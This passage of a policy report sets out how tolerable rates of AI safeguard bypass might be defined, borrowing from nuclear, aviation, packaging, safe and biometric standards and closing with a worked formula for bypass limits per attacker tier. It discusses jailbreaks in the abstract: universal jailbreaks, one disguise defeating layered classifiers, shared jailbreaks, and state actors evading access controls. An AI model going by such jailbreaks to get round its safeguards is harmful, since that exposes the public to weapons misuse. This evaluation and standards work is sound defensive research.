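The institute is a government body, but its tests involve far less work than a state operation. An operation at RAND's fourth level would take roughly 180,000 working hours, more than 25,000 times the seven hours the institute needed for its hardest reported model, although several people may have worked during those seven hours. Intelligence agencies could staff such an operation, but publishing the results would reveal their methods and show rivals which models are easiest to break.

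Success would also be hard to define. A novice who asks for a known weapon recipe is plainly asking for something forbidden, but a state laboratory can ask about virus transmission as part of research that resembles vaccine development. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) summarises examples from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. In May, a user connected to a military research institute asked Claude to draft a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Claude refused, and the user turned to less restricted models. Whether a partial answer to such a request would count as a bypass depends on the user's intentions, which a tester cannot simulate with a list of forbidden questions.

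Anthropic's cases are the closest public evidence about state users, and they suggest that access limits do not reliably keep them out. According to Anthropic's report, quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026), state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls". Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

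We cannot calculate a bypass rate from these numbers, because Anthropic can count only the users it identified, and the most capable state groups are presumably the hardest to identify. The cases also come from models with different levels of protection. Anthropic says the safeguards on its 2025 models were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons, because those models could not meaningfully help sophisticated users with dangerous research. It no longer gives that assurance about its current models, and has restricted a wider range of biological questions on models such as Fable 5.

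RAND's (2026) strategy for preventing AI-enabled biological attacks suggests that cutting off information and materials may disrupt a lone individual with few resources, but that a well-funded group or state programme can work around such barriers and may respond more to higher costs or a greater chance of being caught. If so, even an accurate estimate of how often a state could bypass an AI model's safeguards would measure only part of the protection against it.

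## How do other regulators decide how much accident risk is acceptable?

Regulators of nuclear power, chemical plants and aircraft first decide how much harm people should have to live with, then work out how often equipment may fail. Most of their calculations don't apply to jailbreaks, because they assume that failures happen at a steady rate, whereas attackers deliberately look for weaknesses. A standard for AI safeguards could still copy the stricter limits for graver harms, the duty to keep improving after meeting the minimum, and the practice of deciding publicly how much harm to tolerate.

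### Britain's tolerability framework

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety in Britain, developed its approach after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the regulator publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, and wrote that public opinion should underlie the evaluation. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). It invited comments on the document and revised it in 1992, after a second inquiry examined its standards.

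The document distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. An acceptable risk is one people are prepared to take more or less as it is. People put up with a tolerable risk in return for some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it and expecting it to be reduced further where possible.

HSE later extended this approach to other hazards in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which divides risks into three regions. The table combines figures from that document with HSE's expectations for sites that handle large amounts of dangerous substances, taken from its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*.

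| Region | Yearly risk of death for one person | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost |
| Tolerable | Between the other two regions | Show, for the particular site, that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Follow relevant, up-to-date good practice |

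"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, means that the operator must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. In 2001, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in its own cost-benefit analyses. At that value, a precaution that prevents one death every ten years on average is worth £100,000 a year. An operator would have to adopt it even if it cost somewhat more, because the comparison is deliberately weighted towards safety.

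HSE based the one-in-a-million boundary on a comparison with the risks people already run, which average about one in 100 a year over a lifetime. The upper limits reflect international agreements and the activities that are hardest to control. For accidents that kill many people at once, HSE started from a political judgement about industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger from the plants, and ministers decided that it was just tolerable after improvements. HSE used that level of risk to set a general criterion that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years at a single major site.

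HSE says these limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, less than a twentieth of the limit for workers. In practice, the main constraints on operators are the duty to reduce risk and HSE's expectation that they adopt established good practice as a minimum, whatever their risk estimates show.

### American nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ties its safety goals to risks Americans already face. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For the population near the plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. According to NRC staff, the policy statement containing these goals was not a regulation, but it influenced the agency's guidelines on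 when to require changes at existing plants.

Engineers cannot check a plant against a share of all accidental deaths, so they need a figure for the plant itself. Suppose other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year. The goal then allows a risk of one in two million. If a neighbour would have a one-in-200 chance of dying in a severe reactor accident, the plant may have at most one such accident in 10,000 years. Engineers can compare that figure with estimates of how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail. These numbers are only examples, but NRC (1998) describes regulatory guidelines that similarly use metrics derived from the goals. The staff paper also records that the commissioners told staff in 1990 to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough".

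The goals are yearly averages, which can hide short periods of much higher risk, so the staff suggested that a separate goal might be appropriate for temporary conditions, such as certain stages of a reactor shutdown. An annual limit on bypasses would have the same weakness. A model that was secure for 50 weeks and vulnerable to a public jailbreak for two might meet the limit, although attackers could do all their damage in those two weeks.

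### Aviation's one in a billion

Aircraft designers have to meet a different limit for each level of failure severity. The table gives the limits in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), US Federal Aviation Administration guidance for large aircraft.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
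| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It concluded that severe accidents caused by systems should happen less than once in ten million flight hours. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share of that limit, which came to one in a billion hours,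 or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers measure how often each part fails and combine the results. If three independent control channels each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The calculation is wrong if one fault can disable all three, so the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It also forbids designs in which a single failure is catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

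The FAA applies its probability limits only to hazards that it calls "statistically controllable", and a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, manufacturers can use development assurance, a planned series of checks for mistakes in the requirements and design, which becomes stricter as the possible harm grows. The FAA sets no probability limit for some evacuation equipment, because emergencies vary too much for anyone to calculate a probability. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

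### IEC 61508 and safety equipment

The International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 61508 in 1997 (Ladkin, 2008). The standard covers electronic systems that keep other equipment safe, such as one that closes a valve when pipe pressure gets too high. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) sets out the standard's four safety integrity levels for systems that act only when something goes wrong. A level 1 system fails between one in 100 and one in 10 of the times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so a level 4 system fails between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 times.

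The level depends on how much the system has to reduce a risk. Suppose that pressure in a plant would rise dangerously once every ten years and kill 50 people each time if nothing stopped it. HSE's criterion for such an accident is once in 5,000 years, so the safety system must make the accident at least 500 times rarer. It may fail no more than once in 500 demands, which puts it in level 2. The duty to reduce risk further might then push the operator to level 3. The standard defines the bands, but the tolerable accident rate has to come from a regulator or the operator.

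The calculated risk reduction can depend heavily on assumptions. In the 61508 Association's worked example, three pressure sensors feed a control unit that can close either of two valves. In the first calculation, the system reduces risk 777-fold. If faults more often disable several sensors at once, the figure drops to 717, and if yearly tests also miss some faults, it drops to 295. Faults that disable both valves account for nearly three quarters of the system's chance of failure in the first calculation, even though the example assumes that only 10% of valve faults do this.

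These calculations cover only random hardware failures. Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial safety equipment, defines a random failure as one that happens at a random time because hardware has deteriorated. ABB, another manufacturer, notes that meeting a level also depends on the system's architecture and its systematic capability, which concerns design mistakes and similar faults.

### Why the arithmetic fails against attackers

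A valve's past failure rate is a fair guide to its future one because valves fail from wear, not because someone is trying to make them fail, but a classifier's failure rate depends on who is writing the prompts. A classifier that misses 0.1% of a random sample of harmful requests has the same failure rate as a valve at the boundary between levels 2 and 3. But attackers don't choose requests at random, and one shared jailbreak could sharply raise the classifier's failure rate within a day, even if nobody has changed the classifier.

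Layers of safeguards are also less independent than the parts of an aircraft. If refusal training, a classifier for requests and a classifier for answers each miss 1% of harmful requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one harmful request in a million gets past all three. If one disguise fools all three, the rate could be as high as 1%, which is 10,000 times higher. Under the FAA's definition, a developer that couldn't show that the layers were independent would have to count their joint failure as a single failure, and no single failure may be catastrophic.

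This rule, applied strictly, would forbid a developer from relying on similar AI safeguards as the only barrier between a novice and a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could cite different kinds of barriers that a jailbreak does not remove, such as the difficulty of laboratory work and of obtaining materials. It would then have to check regularly that these barriers still worked, because a better model might help novices overcome them.

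The number of attacks is as hard to predict as their success. Plant operators can often estimate from records how many times a year pressure will rise too high. But a model that becomes known for weak safeguards may attract more attackers, so the number of attacks depends partly on the failure rate. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to assign probabilities even to mistakes by flight crews and maintenance staff, who are trained and trying to avoid accidents. A probability for strangers who are trying to cause harm would be even harder to defend.

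### Accidents and sabotage have separate rules

Defenders of the nuclear and aviation rules could reply that nobody meant these numbers to cover attacks. The FAA's definition of external events includes bird strikes and lightning but excludes sabotage. The American goal for prompt deaths refers to reactor accidents. The attackers a nuclear plant must defeat are described in the design basis threat. On this view, an AI standard should borrow from security rules, not accident rates.

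The reply is right about the engineering figures. A standard should not give a classifier a safety integrity level because it refused 99.9% of a test set. But the security rules don't specify how much harm is tolerable. The design basis threat, for example, sets no limit on deaths if the defence fails. Nuclear regulators can do without one partly because accidents, which have their own limits, are a large part of the danger. The danger from AI misuse comes entirely from attacks, so a limit on accidents would not cover any of it.

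The public can set one limit on deaths that covers both accidents and attacks. It might want a stricter limit for attacks, since HSE observes that people fear some hazards more than others that are equally likely to kill them. Whether or not the limits differ, only the step from tolerable harm to an engineering test needs a different method for attacks.

That method could use failure on demand, the measure in IEC 61508, if a standard counted a whole campaign rather than a single attempt as one demand. The measure would then be the campaign bypass probability for a given attacker tier, grouped into levels that each differ by a factor of ten. Levels this wide suit rough measurements, but testers could confirm only the lowest ones. A trial in which all 300 recruits failed to bypass the safeguards would establish only level 2 with 95% confidence, and level 3 would take about 3,000 recruits. Equipment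 makers reach the stricter levels by multiplying the failure rates of independent parts, but AI developers can't do this while one jailbreak may defeat several safeguards.

### Stricter limits for graver harms

Aviation regulators allow catastrophic failures only one ten-thousandth as often as major ones. An AI standard could similarly allow a fairly high bypass rate for help with phishing emails, a much lower one for ransomware and a lower one still for biological weapons. The principle of setting stricter limits for worse harms doesn't depend on failures being random. It would also let a developer concentrate its most intrusive safeguards on a few subjects, so fewer harmless requests would be refused.

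Existing scales stop well short of the worst misuse. Aviation's highest grade begins at two deaths, while an engineered pandemic might kill millions. HSE's criterion covers larger accidents, and a drafter could extend it by keeping the expected number of deaths constant. One accident that kills 50 people every 5,000 years averages one death per century, so an event that killed a million people would be intolerable if it was likely more than once in 100 million years. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid for risks very different from those of industrial plants, and nobody could verify such a low frequency. Still, the calculation suggests that a limit borrowed from chemical plants would be far too lax for pandemics.

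### A duty to keep improving

The ALARP duty suits defence against attackers because HSE expects operators to review tolerable risks periodically and to consider new knowledge and techniques. Under such a duty, a developer might have argued in 2025 that classifiers were too expensive to be reasonably practicable, but that argument would have been hard to make once Anthropic had reported a much cheaper version. Refusals of harmless requests would also count against a safeguard, so the duty wouldn't require a developer to block everything.

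HSE requires good practice as a minimum, which is similar to a floor based on competitors' safeguards. HSE also warns that a rule based only on the best available controls, which it calls a technology-based criterion, can ignore costs and benefits. Its example is a furniture factory that has to install the equipment that keeps a medicine factory clinically clean. A safeguard floor that ignores differences in capability has the same weakness.

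"Reasonably practicable" is about as vague as the "sufficiently minimized" in OpenAI's policy. But in Britain a regulator outside the company can reject the operator's judgement, and an upper limit on risk applies whatever the cost of meeting it. Vague wording can also make regulators too cautious. In November 2025, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* criticised an "overly conservative, process-driven culture" in British nuclear regulation and recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. The government accepted the recommendations in March 2026. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the government planned to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and appointed a panel to report by June on the framework's use. Lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers, in *A “Radical Reset” or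 Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), questioned how much the changes might reduce regulators' independence.

A duty to improve can work even when nobody knows how exposure translates into deaths. In 2001, HSE described limits for airborne substances that can cause cancer or asthma and have no identifiable safe level. Regulators set each limit at what was reasonably practicable in the job where exposure was hardest to control, and employers had to reduce exposure further where they could. A safeguard standard could similarly set a minimum for something testers can measure, such as the expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak. The minimum could start at the level good developers already reach and rise as defences improve, while researchers work on estimates of harm.

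### Who chooses the top-level figure

HSE wrote in its nuclear document that final judgements about tolerable risk are "not matters for experts alone" but for the people who bear the risks. HSE's figures only partly meet that standard. Ministers answerable to Parliament judged the risk at Canvey Island, and the public commented on the nuclear guidelines, but HSE officials turned those judgements into numbers.

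Aviation is a counterexample, because its one-in-a-billion limit came from a regulator's rough estimates and has lasted for decades. The FAA says it has kept the values because the safety achieved in service remains acceptable. Regulators could correct the limit if it proved too lax, since aircraft fly constantly and crashes are hard to miss. Passengers also choose to fly, whereas someone killed by a biological weapon made with an AI model's help would not have chosen the risk. With AI, there may also be no run of smaller disasters to show that the limit was wrong. Both differences strengthen the case for settling the figure in public before regulators rely on it.

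## How do regulators set limits for products that people try to defeat?

Standards for child-resistant packaging, safes and biometric locks allow for some people getting past the protection. Each specifies who the opponent is, how much time or how many tries they get, and how often they may succeed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets no such number for painkillers designed to deter abuse and instead looks for a fall in actual abuse. A standard for AI safeguards could use much of this method but not the percentages, because a burglar who breaks into a safe opens only that safe, while a jailbreak can work for every user until the developer fixes it.

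| Product | Opponent in the test | Limit on failure | Outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-resistant packaging | Children aged 42 to 51 months, with ten minutes and one demonstration | 15% may get in within five minutes, 20% within ten | Children aged 52 to 59 months |
| Safes rated TL-15 or TL-30 | Two testers with common hand tools | No entry in 15 or 30 minutes of work | Crews with torches or explosives |
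| Fingerprint and face recognition | Testers with 14 types of fake | 7% or 15% of each type accepted, depending on the level | Attackers who feed images in past the camera |
| Abuse-deterrent opioids | People who crush, snort or inject the drug | No fixed number | People who swallow several intact pills |

### Child-resistant packaging

American law requires many medicines and household chemicals to come in packaging that young children find hard to open. In the test set out in eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging*, an adult gives two children identical packages and asks them to open them. After five minutes, the adult opens another package in front of them without explaining how, and tells any child who hasn't yet used their teeth that they may. The children then get five more minutes. They can talk to and watch each other throughout the test.

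Testers of a child-resistant package begin with 50 children. The package passes if no more than three open it in the first five minutes and no more than five in the full ten. It fails if at least 11 open it in the first five minutes or at least 15 in the full ten. If the result falls in between, testers add another 50 children, up to a total of 200. If a fifth of all children could open a package, and each child's result was independent, the package would have only about a 5% chance of meeting the ten-minute passing limit with the first 50. People testing AI safeguards could use a similar sequence to reject weak ones after a few recruits, although confirming a success rate of 1% or less would still take about 300.

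The rule requires packaging that is "significantly difficult" for children under five to open within a reasonable time, not packaging that no child can open. The panel also leaves out the oldest children in that age group, whom the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) describes as the most capable in the population at risk. Some companies and testers had asked the commission to make the test easier for pills in individual blisters. The commission refused, partly because the test already excluded those older children and allowed "a liberal 20% failure rate". This is a good reason not to loosen the limit, but it doesn't explain why the limit is 20% rather than 10%.

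A blister pack fails only if a child gets to the number of pills that could seriously harm a 25-pound child, or to more than eight pills, whichever is fewer. Counting universal jailbreaks but not narrow ones follows similar logic, since it tolerates a small amount of access. But the packaging limit depends on the substance, whereas tests of AI safeguards often use one cut-off, such as 75% of requests, for every domain. An AI standard could use expert judgment of how many answers, and which ones, would make a real difference in each domain. In some domains, one answer might be enough.

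### Why the rule also tests adults

The same packages must be easy for adults to use. At least 90 of 100 people aged 50 to 70 must be able to open a package within five minutes, then open and properly close an identical one within a minute. Until the 1995 revision, the panel consisted of people aged 18 to 45, who had five minutes to open and close one package.

The commission changed the panel because awkward packaging was putting children at risk. Between 22% and 64% of 800 younger adults, depending on the type of package, had found it difficult to use packages that passed the old test. Many people left the caps off or moved the contents to another container, and about four in ten of them gave difficulty as the reason. In one study of children who had accidentally swallowed medicine, 17% of the medicines had come in child-resistant packaging that nobody had closed properly. This evidence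 strongly counters the criticism that the revised test was about convenience rather than safety, because it shows that difficult packaging leads some adults to stop using the caps that protect children.

AI safeguards might have the same problem. If a model refuses too many harmless requests, a company building a product on it could switch to a model with weaker safeguards, which anyone using the product could then misuse. A cap on refusals of harmless requests could therefore improve safety as well as convenience. To know how much it would help, a regulator would need to measure how many companies switch because of refusals rather than price or quality.

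The packaging rule also lets manufacturers sell one size of a product in ordinary packaging, with a warning label, for elderly or disabled people. Customers can ask for their prescriptions in ordinary packaging too. These exceptions resemble giving trusted users a model with fewer safeguards, and carry a similar risk. In the study of swallowed medicines, another 40% had not been bought in child-resistant packaging, though the exceptions may account for only some of these. A developer that offers trusted access should count misuse through that route when it estimates how much bypass remains.

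### Safes

Safe ratings state how long a safe resists a particular kind of attack. UL, an American testing organisation, defines them in its standard *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011). In a TL-30 test, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two testers have 30 minutes of working time to open the door or cut a hole of six square inches through the door or front face. A TL-15 test allows 15 minutes.

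Rules for tools can be specific enough that two laboratories can run nearly the same test. One rating for home safes limits testers to hammers of up to eight pounds and pry bars of up to five feet, according to American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021), which applies to buildings, similarly defines the threat by the tools, the number of attackers and the sophistication of the attack.

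Working time includes only the seconds when a tool is touching the safe, according to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, so a real burglary takes much longer. An AI standard would also have to specify whether testers' hours include waiting, opening new accounts and reading about past jailbreaks. Otherwise, one laboratory could record 40 hours for the same work that another records as 100.

UL deals with stronger attackers by adding classes. UL (2009) lists ratings for safes that resist cutting torches as well as tools, and one class, TXTL-60X6, that also covers explosives and attacks on the body as well as the door. None of these classes guarantees that a safe can't be opened. The TL-15 label signifies only "a limited degree of protection", according to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*. A buyer knows what the rating covers and can pay for a higher one.

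TL-rated safes must also weigh at least 750 pounds or come with instructions for anchoring them. Otherwise, burglars could carry the safe away and work on it for far longer than the 30 minutes tested. Similarly, an attacker who steals a model's weights can work on the model for longer than a safeguard test allows.

Insurers may require a safe to have a particular rating for a given level of cover, so a company with a financial interest in preventing burglaries decides how much resistance is enough. This works for safes because the owner and the insurer bear most of the loss. An AI developer bears little of the harm from a biological attack unless the law makes it pay, so it has less reason to choose a high enough rating. A government could take the insurer's role by requiring higher safeguard ratings for models that could do more harm.

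Resistance time also gives little protection unless somebody responds to the attack. Thirty minutes of resistance helps if an alarm brings the police in ten, but not if nobody will notice the break-in all weekend. Similarly, if a model takes 40 hours to jailbreak and the developer never checks suspicious accounts, a patient attacker will get through. The same model offers much better protection if the developer usually detects such attackers within ten hours.

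### Fake fingerprints and faces

Phones and identity checks use biometrics such as fingerprints and faces, which attackers try to fake. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, certifies biometric products using independent laboratories. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) requires the laboratory to make 14 types of fakes, each made by a different method. A product for unlocking devices may accept up to 15% of the fakes of each type at the lower levels of certification and up to 7% at the higher levels. A product that compares a selfie with an identity document may accept up to 7% of each type and must accept less than 4% of all the fakes together.

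Limiting each type separately matters because an average can hide one method that always works. If a product accepted every fake of one type and none of the other 13, and the laboratory tried each type equally often, its average would be about 7%, but it would fail the limit for that one type. An AI standard could likewise limit the success rate of each jailbreak technique, because attackers who learn of one that works well will stop using the others.

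FIDO sets a separate limit for strangers who use their own finger or face without trying to deceive the system. At its highest level for unlocking devices, the product may accept at most one in 10,000 of them, so the limit for fakes is 700 times as high. The Alliance warns that the rate for strangers gives no information about deliberate attacks. Similarly, a model's refusal rate for plainly worded harmful requests is poor evidence of how well it resists jailbreaks.

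FIDO explains that its limits take account of random variation between tests. A manufacturer whose product was exactly at the limit could fail by bad luck, so manufacturers aim well below it. If such a product had an even chance of passing on each of the 14 types, and the results were independent, its chance of passing all of them would be about one in 16,000. Certified products should therefore usually perform better than the 7% or 15% limit suggests. This reasoning is weaker if manufacturers can repeat failed tests until they pass, so an AI standard that relied on it should limit retests or require developers to report them all.

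A 2018 FIDO Alliance draft required products to accept fewer than 20% of attempts for most types of fake and fewer than 50% for all types. In 2020 the Alliance lowered the limit to 7%, and in 2021 it added the level that allows 15%. The 2020 revision also raised the share of genuine users a product may reject to 5%, from 3% in a 2017 draft. Stopping more fakes can mean rejecting more real people, so FIDO has to limit both errors. Current products must reject fewer than 5% or 7% of genuine users, depending on the level.

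These limits apply to a single try, which may include several captures before the system decides. Laboratories turn off any cap on repeated tries during testing, but in use, face checks must allow no more than five. At 7% per try, five independent tries would succeed about 30% of the time. FIDO applies the same arithmetic when people register several fingers, because each finger gives a stranger another chance to match. If one finger has a false acceptance rate of one in 50,000, a person can register up to five before the total exceeds FIDO's limit of one in 10,000. A per-attempt limit for AI models would need a similar rule for repeated attempts.

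*ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (iBeta, 2022) describes another, much stricter laboratory programme. iBeta's Level 2 test allows testers $300 of materials for each of five types of fake, such as silicone or resin masks, and passes a product only if at most 1% get through. The test follows ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing defences against fakes. That standard's conformance clause, reproduced by nlfnorm.cz, covers how evaluators plan, run and report a test. Agreeing on a test method is easier than agreeing on how much failure to tolerate, so AI developers and governments could standardise their tests first and set different limits for different harms later.

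FIDO does much less about attackers who skip the camera and feed a deepfake directly into the system. The manufacturer only has to document its protections against this, and the laboratory checks the documents. The Alliance says future versions may require laboratories to attempt such attacks. A product can therefore pass every test that presents fakes to the camera and still be vulnerable to a more technical attacker, and a buyer might not realise this from the certificate. An AI standard should list the kinds of attack that its tests did not include.

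### Opioids that are harder to abuse

Some people crush opioid painkillers to snort or inject them, so manufacturers have designed pills that resist crushing or turn into a gel when dissolved. The FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015) explains how a company can show that such a design works. Laboratory staff first try to defeat it with tools such as spoons and coffee grinders, then with more sophisticated methods if needed, and record how much effort it takes. The FDA suggests asking people who abuse opioids how they would defeat the design. Other studies measure how quickly the drug enters the blood and how much volunteers like it.

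In the studies of liking, volunteers rate the drug from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. The company compares the average peak rating for the new pill, T, with the rating for a conventional one, C, after somebody has crushed or otherwise altered both. The new pill has to satisfy:

C − T > δ × (C − 50)

Here δ is a fraction between 0 and 1 that the company chooses before the study. If the conventional pill averages 80 and δ is 0.3, the new pill must average less than 71, and the difference must be unlikely to be due to chance. The FDA's formula specifies how to compare the pills but lets the company decide how large the reduction must be.

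The FDA says it does not set a number because it expects manufacturers to keep improving their designs, so a reduction that is meaningful today may not be later. It therefore judges each product against others on the market. If a similar abuse-deterrent drug has already been approved, the new one should normally be compared with it instead of a conventional pill. The standard rises as products improve, much like a floor for AI safeguards based on what other developers have achieved.

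The FDA accepts that abuse-deterrent opioids may always be abused to some extent, because the pill must eventually deliver the opioid to the patient. The designs available in 2015 had not been shown to deter the most common form of abuse, swallowing several intact pills. The FDA also wants conventional opioids to remain available for some patients, such as people in hospice care who have difficulty swallowing. According to RAPS's *FDA Finalizes Approach to Abuse Deterrent Opioids*, labels should state that abuse is still possible. AI developers could likewise publish what their safeguards have not been shown to prevent.

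A deterrent can also cause harm by moving abuse elsewhere. If a pill is hard to snort but easy to inject, some people may start injecting it, which spreads infectious diseases. AI safeguards can likewise push attackers towards models with published weights, so a regulator should check how capable those models are before tightening the limit on one company's model.

In addition to laboratory tests, the FDA requires companies that claim abuse-deterrent properties to study whether abuse, addiction, overdoses and deaths fall after the drug goes on sale. These studies compare the drug with other opioids, because better education or policing could also reduce abuse. AI regulators could look for similar changes in common crimes such as fraud, though it would be hard to isolate the effect of one model's safeguards. Biological attacks are too rare for this method, and waiting for enough of them to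 measure a trend would defeat the purpose of the safeguards.

### What an AI standard could borrow

A standard could combine these approaches in one rating. For example, a model might receive a certain class if two experienced red-teamers, with access to public jailbreaks and $5,000 of computing, found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in 80 hours of work, and if the model refused no more than one in 1,000 harmless biology questions. These numbers are illustrative. A different laboratory could repeat the test, and a regulator could require a higher class for a more capable model. A stronger team working slightly longer might still break the model, so the rating should come with a note that it does not cover such a team.

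The percentages allowed under the other standards would be far too high for the worst kinds of AI misuse. A child who opens a bottle, or a thief who unlocks a phone, usually harms one person or household. If a fifth of novices could get complete instructions for a biological weapon, one of them might harm thousands of people. For less serious misuse, such as help with spam, a limit of 15% or 20% could be reasonable.

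Four-year-olds are probably about as good at opening bottles now as they were in the 1970s, so the commission can keep the same panel test for decades. Jailbreaking techniques change much faster, so an 80-hour rating would need an expiry date.

### Why copying matters

A safe's rating describes the work that every burglary requires. If 100 two-person crews each spend 30 minutes breaking into a TL-30 safe, the total is 100 hours of labour. Learning from another crew might make the work faster, but each crew still needs the tools and has to cut through the metal.

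The time needed to find a jailbreak is mostly a cost for the first attacker. If the search takes S hours, N people use the result, and each needs u hours to apply it, the average cost per person is:

S/N + u

If a jailbreak takes 100 hours to find and 10,000 people use it, the search time averages 36 seconds per user, plus the few minutes each person needs to paste a prompt. An 80-hour rating therefore helps a regulator judge how hard a model is to break the first time, but is of little use for judging how hard it is for the next person.

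Other standards only partly account for attackers copying each other's methods. A method for making fake faces can spread, but each fake must match a particular victim. Child-resistant packaging tests come closer to the jailbreak case, since the children see a demonstration and can copy each other. The share of children allowed to open the package rises only from 15% before the demonstration to 20% after it, presumably because a child who knows how the cap works may still lack the strength or coordination to open it. A person who receives a working jailbreak needs neither to get past the model.

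AI testers could still include a demonstration in which they give novices a jailbreak that became public a week earlier and count how many get help the model is meant to withhold. Almost none would succeed if the developer had fixed the jailbreak, but otherwise most probably would, unless the developer's monitoring stopped them. This would test repairs and account bans, which a timed search for new jailbreaks mostly leaves out.

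AI developers can update a model for all its users at once, whereas safe manufacturers cannot repair every safe they have sold at once. The harm from a published jailbreak therefore depends heavily on how quickly the developer updates the model. If 500 people a day try a jailbreak, about 500 will have tried it if the developer fixes it in one day, and about 3,500 if the fix takes a week.

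## How can a limit on harm be turned into a bypass limit for each kind of attacker?

A regulator that has decided how much harm to tolerate can work backwards to a bypass limit for each attacker tier. It splits the tolerable harm between the tiers, then divides each tier's share by the number of attackers in it and by the extra harm each could cause with the model's help. These inputs are often uncertain by a factor of ten or more, so the results are more useful as rough ranges than as exact percentages.

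### The formula

The calculation covers one kind of disaster at a time, such as a biological attack that kills thousands of people. It needs three numbers for each tier: the number of attackers who run a campaign in a year (N), the campaign bypass probability (b), and the uplift (s), which here is the increase in an attacker's chance of causing the disaster. Then:

expected added events a year = sum over all tiers of N × b × s

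"Expected" means the average over many years, so 0.002 events a year is one event every 500 years on average. "Added" means that the sum leaves out attacks that would have happened without the model. If the regulator gives a tier a share H of the total, the highest bypass probability it can allow for that tier is:

b = H / (N × s)

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly argues that misuse thresholds should start from expected harm, and that the harm estimate should account for how the developer releases the model as well as what the model can do. In the formula, b depends mostly on the release conditions and s on the model's abilities.

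The formula assumes that an attacker gets either all of the help or none of it, and that the number of attackers stays the same however good the safeguards are. It still works when one shared jailbreak helps many attackers at once, because the average total harm is the sum of each campaign's average harm whether or not the campaigns are independent. But b must then be averaged over the whole year, including any weeks when a public jailbreak works.

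### A worked example

Every input in this table is invented. The regulator tolerates 0.002 added events a year and divides them between three tiers.

| Tier | Attackers a year (N) | Uplift (s) | Share of the budget | Highest campaign bypass probability | Attempts per campaign | Highest per-attempt bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 20% | 50 | 0.45% |
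| Skilled individuals | 20 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 4% | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| One organised group | 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 2% | 100,000 | 0.00002% |

If every novice got the withheld help, they would add 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 events a year. Their share of the budget is 0.0002, so at most one novice in five may succeed. The skilled individuals would add 0.02 events a year without safeguards, and their share is 0.0008, so their bypass limit is 4%. The group would add 0.05 and its share is 0.001, so its limit is 2%. Without safeguards, the three tiers together would add 0.071 events a year, or about one every 14 years. Their shares total 0.002, so the safeguards have to prevent about 97% of the added risk.

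The last column comes from solving the formula for repeated attempts for the chance of success on each attempt, assuming that attempts are independent and that account bans cut novices off early. The campaign limits for novices and the group differ by a factor of ten, but their per-attempt limits differ by a factor of about 22,000, mostly because the group makes many more attempts. Since real attempts are not independent, a standard should set the campaign limit and treat the per-attempt figure as a rough guide.

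A campaign limit also restricts how long a public jailbreak can keep working. If the safeguards fail only while such a jailbreak works, and attackers start at random times and finish quickly, public jailbreaks can work for a total of about ten weeks a year under the limit for novices, two weeks under the limit for skilled individuals and one week under the limit for the group. These periods would be shorter if a campaign lasted a month, because the attacker could use a jailbreak that appeared at any point during it.

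### What changes the limits

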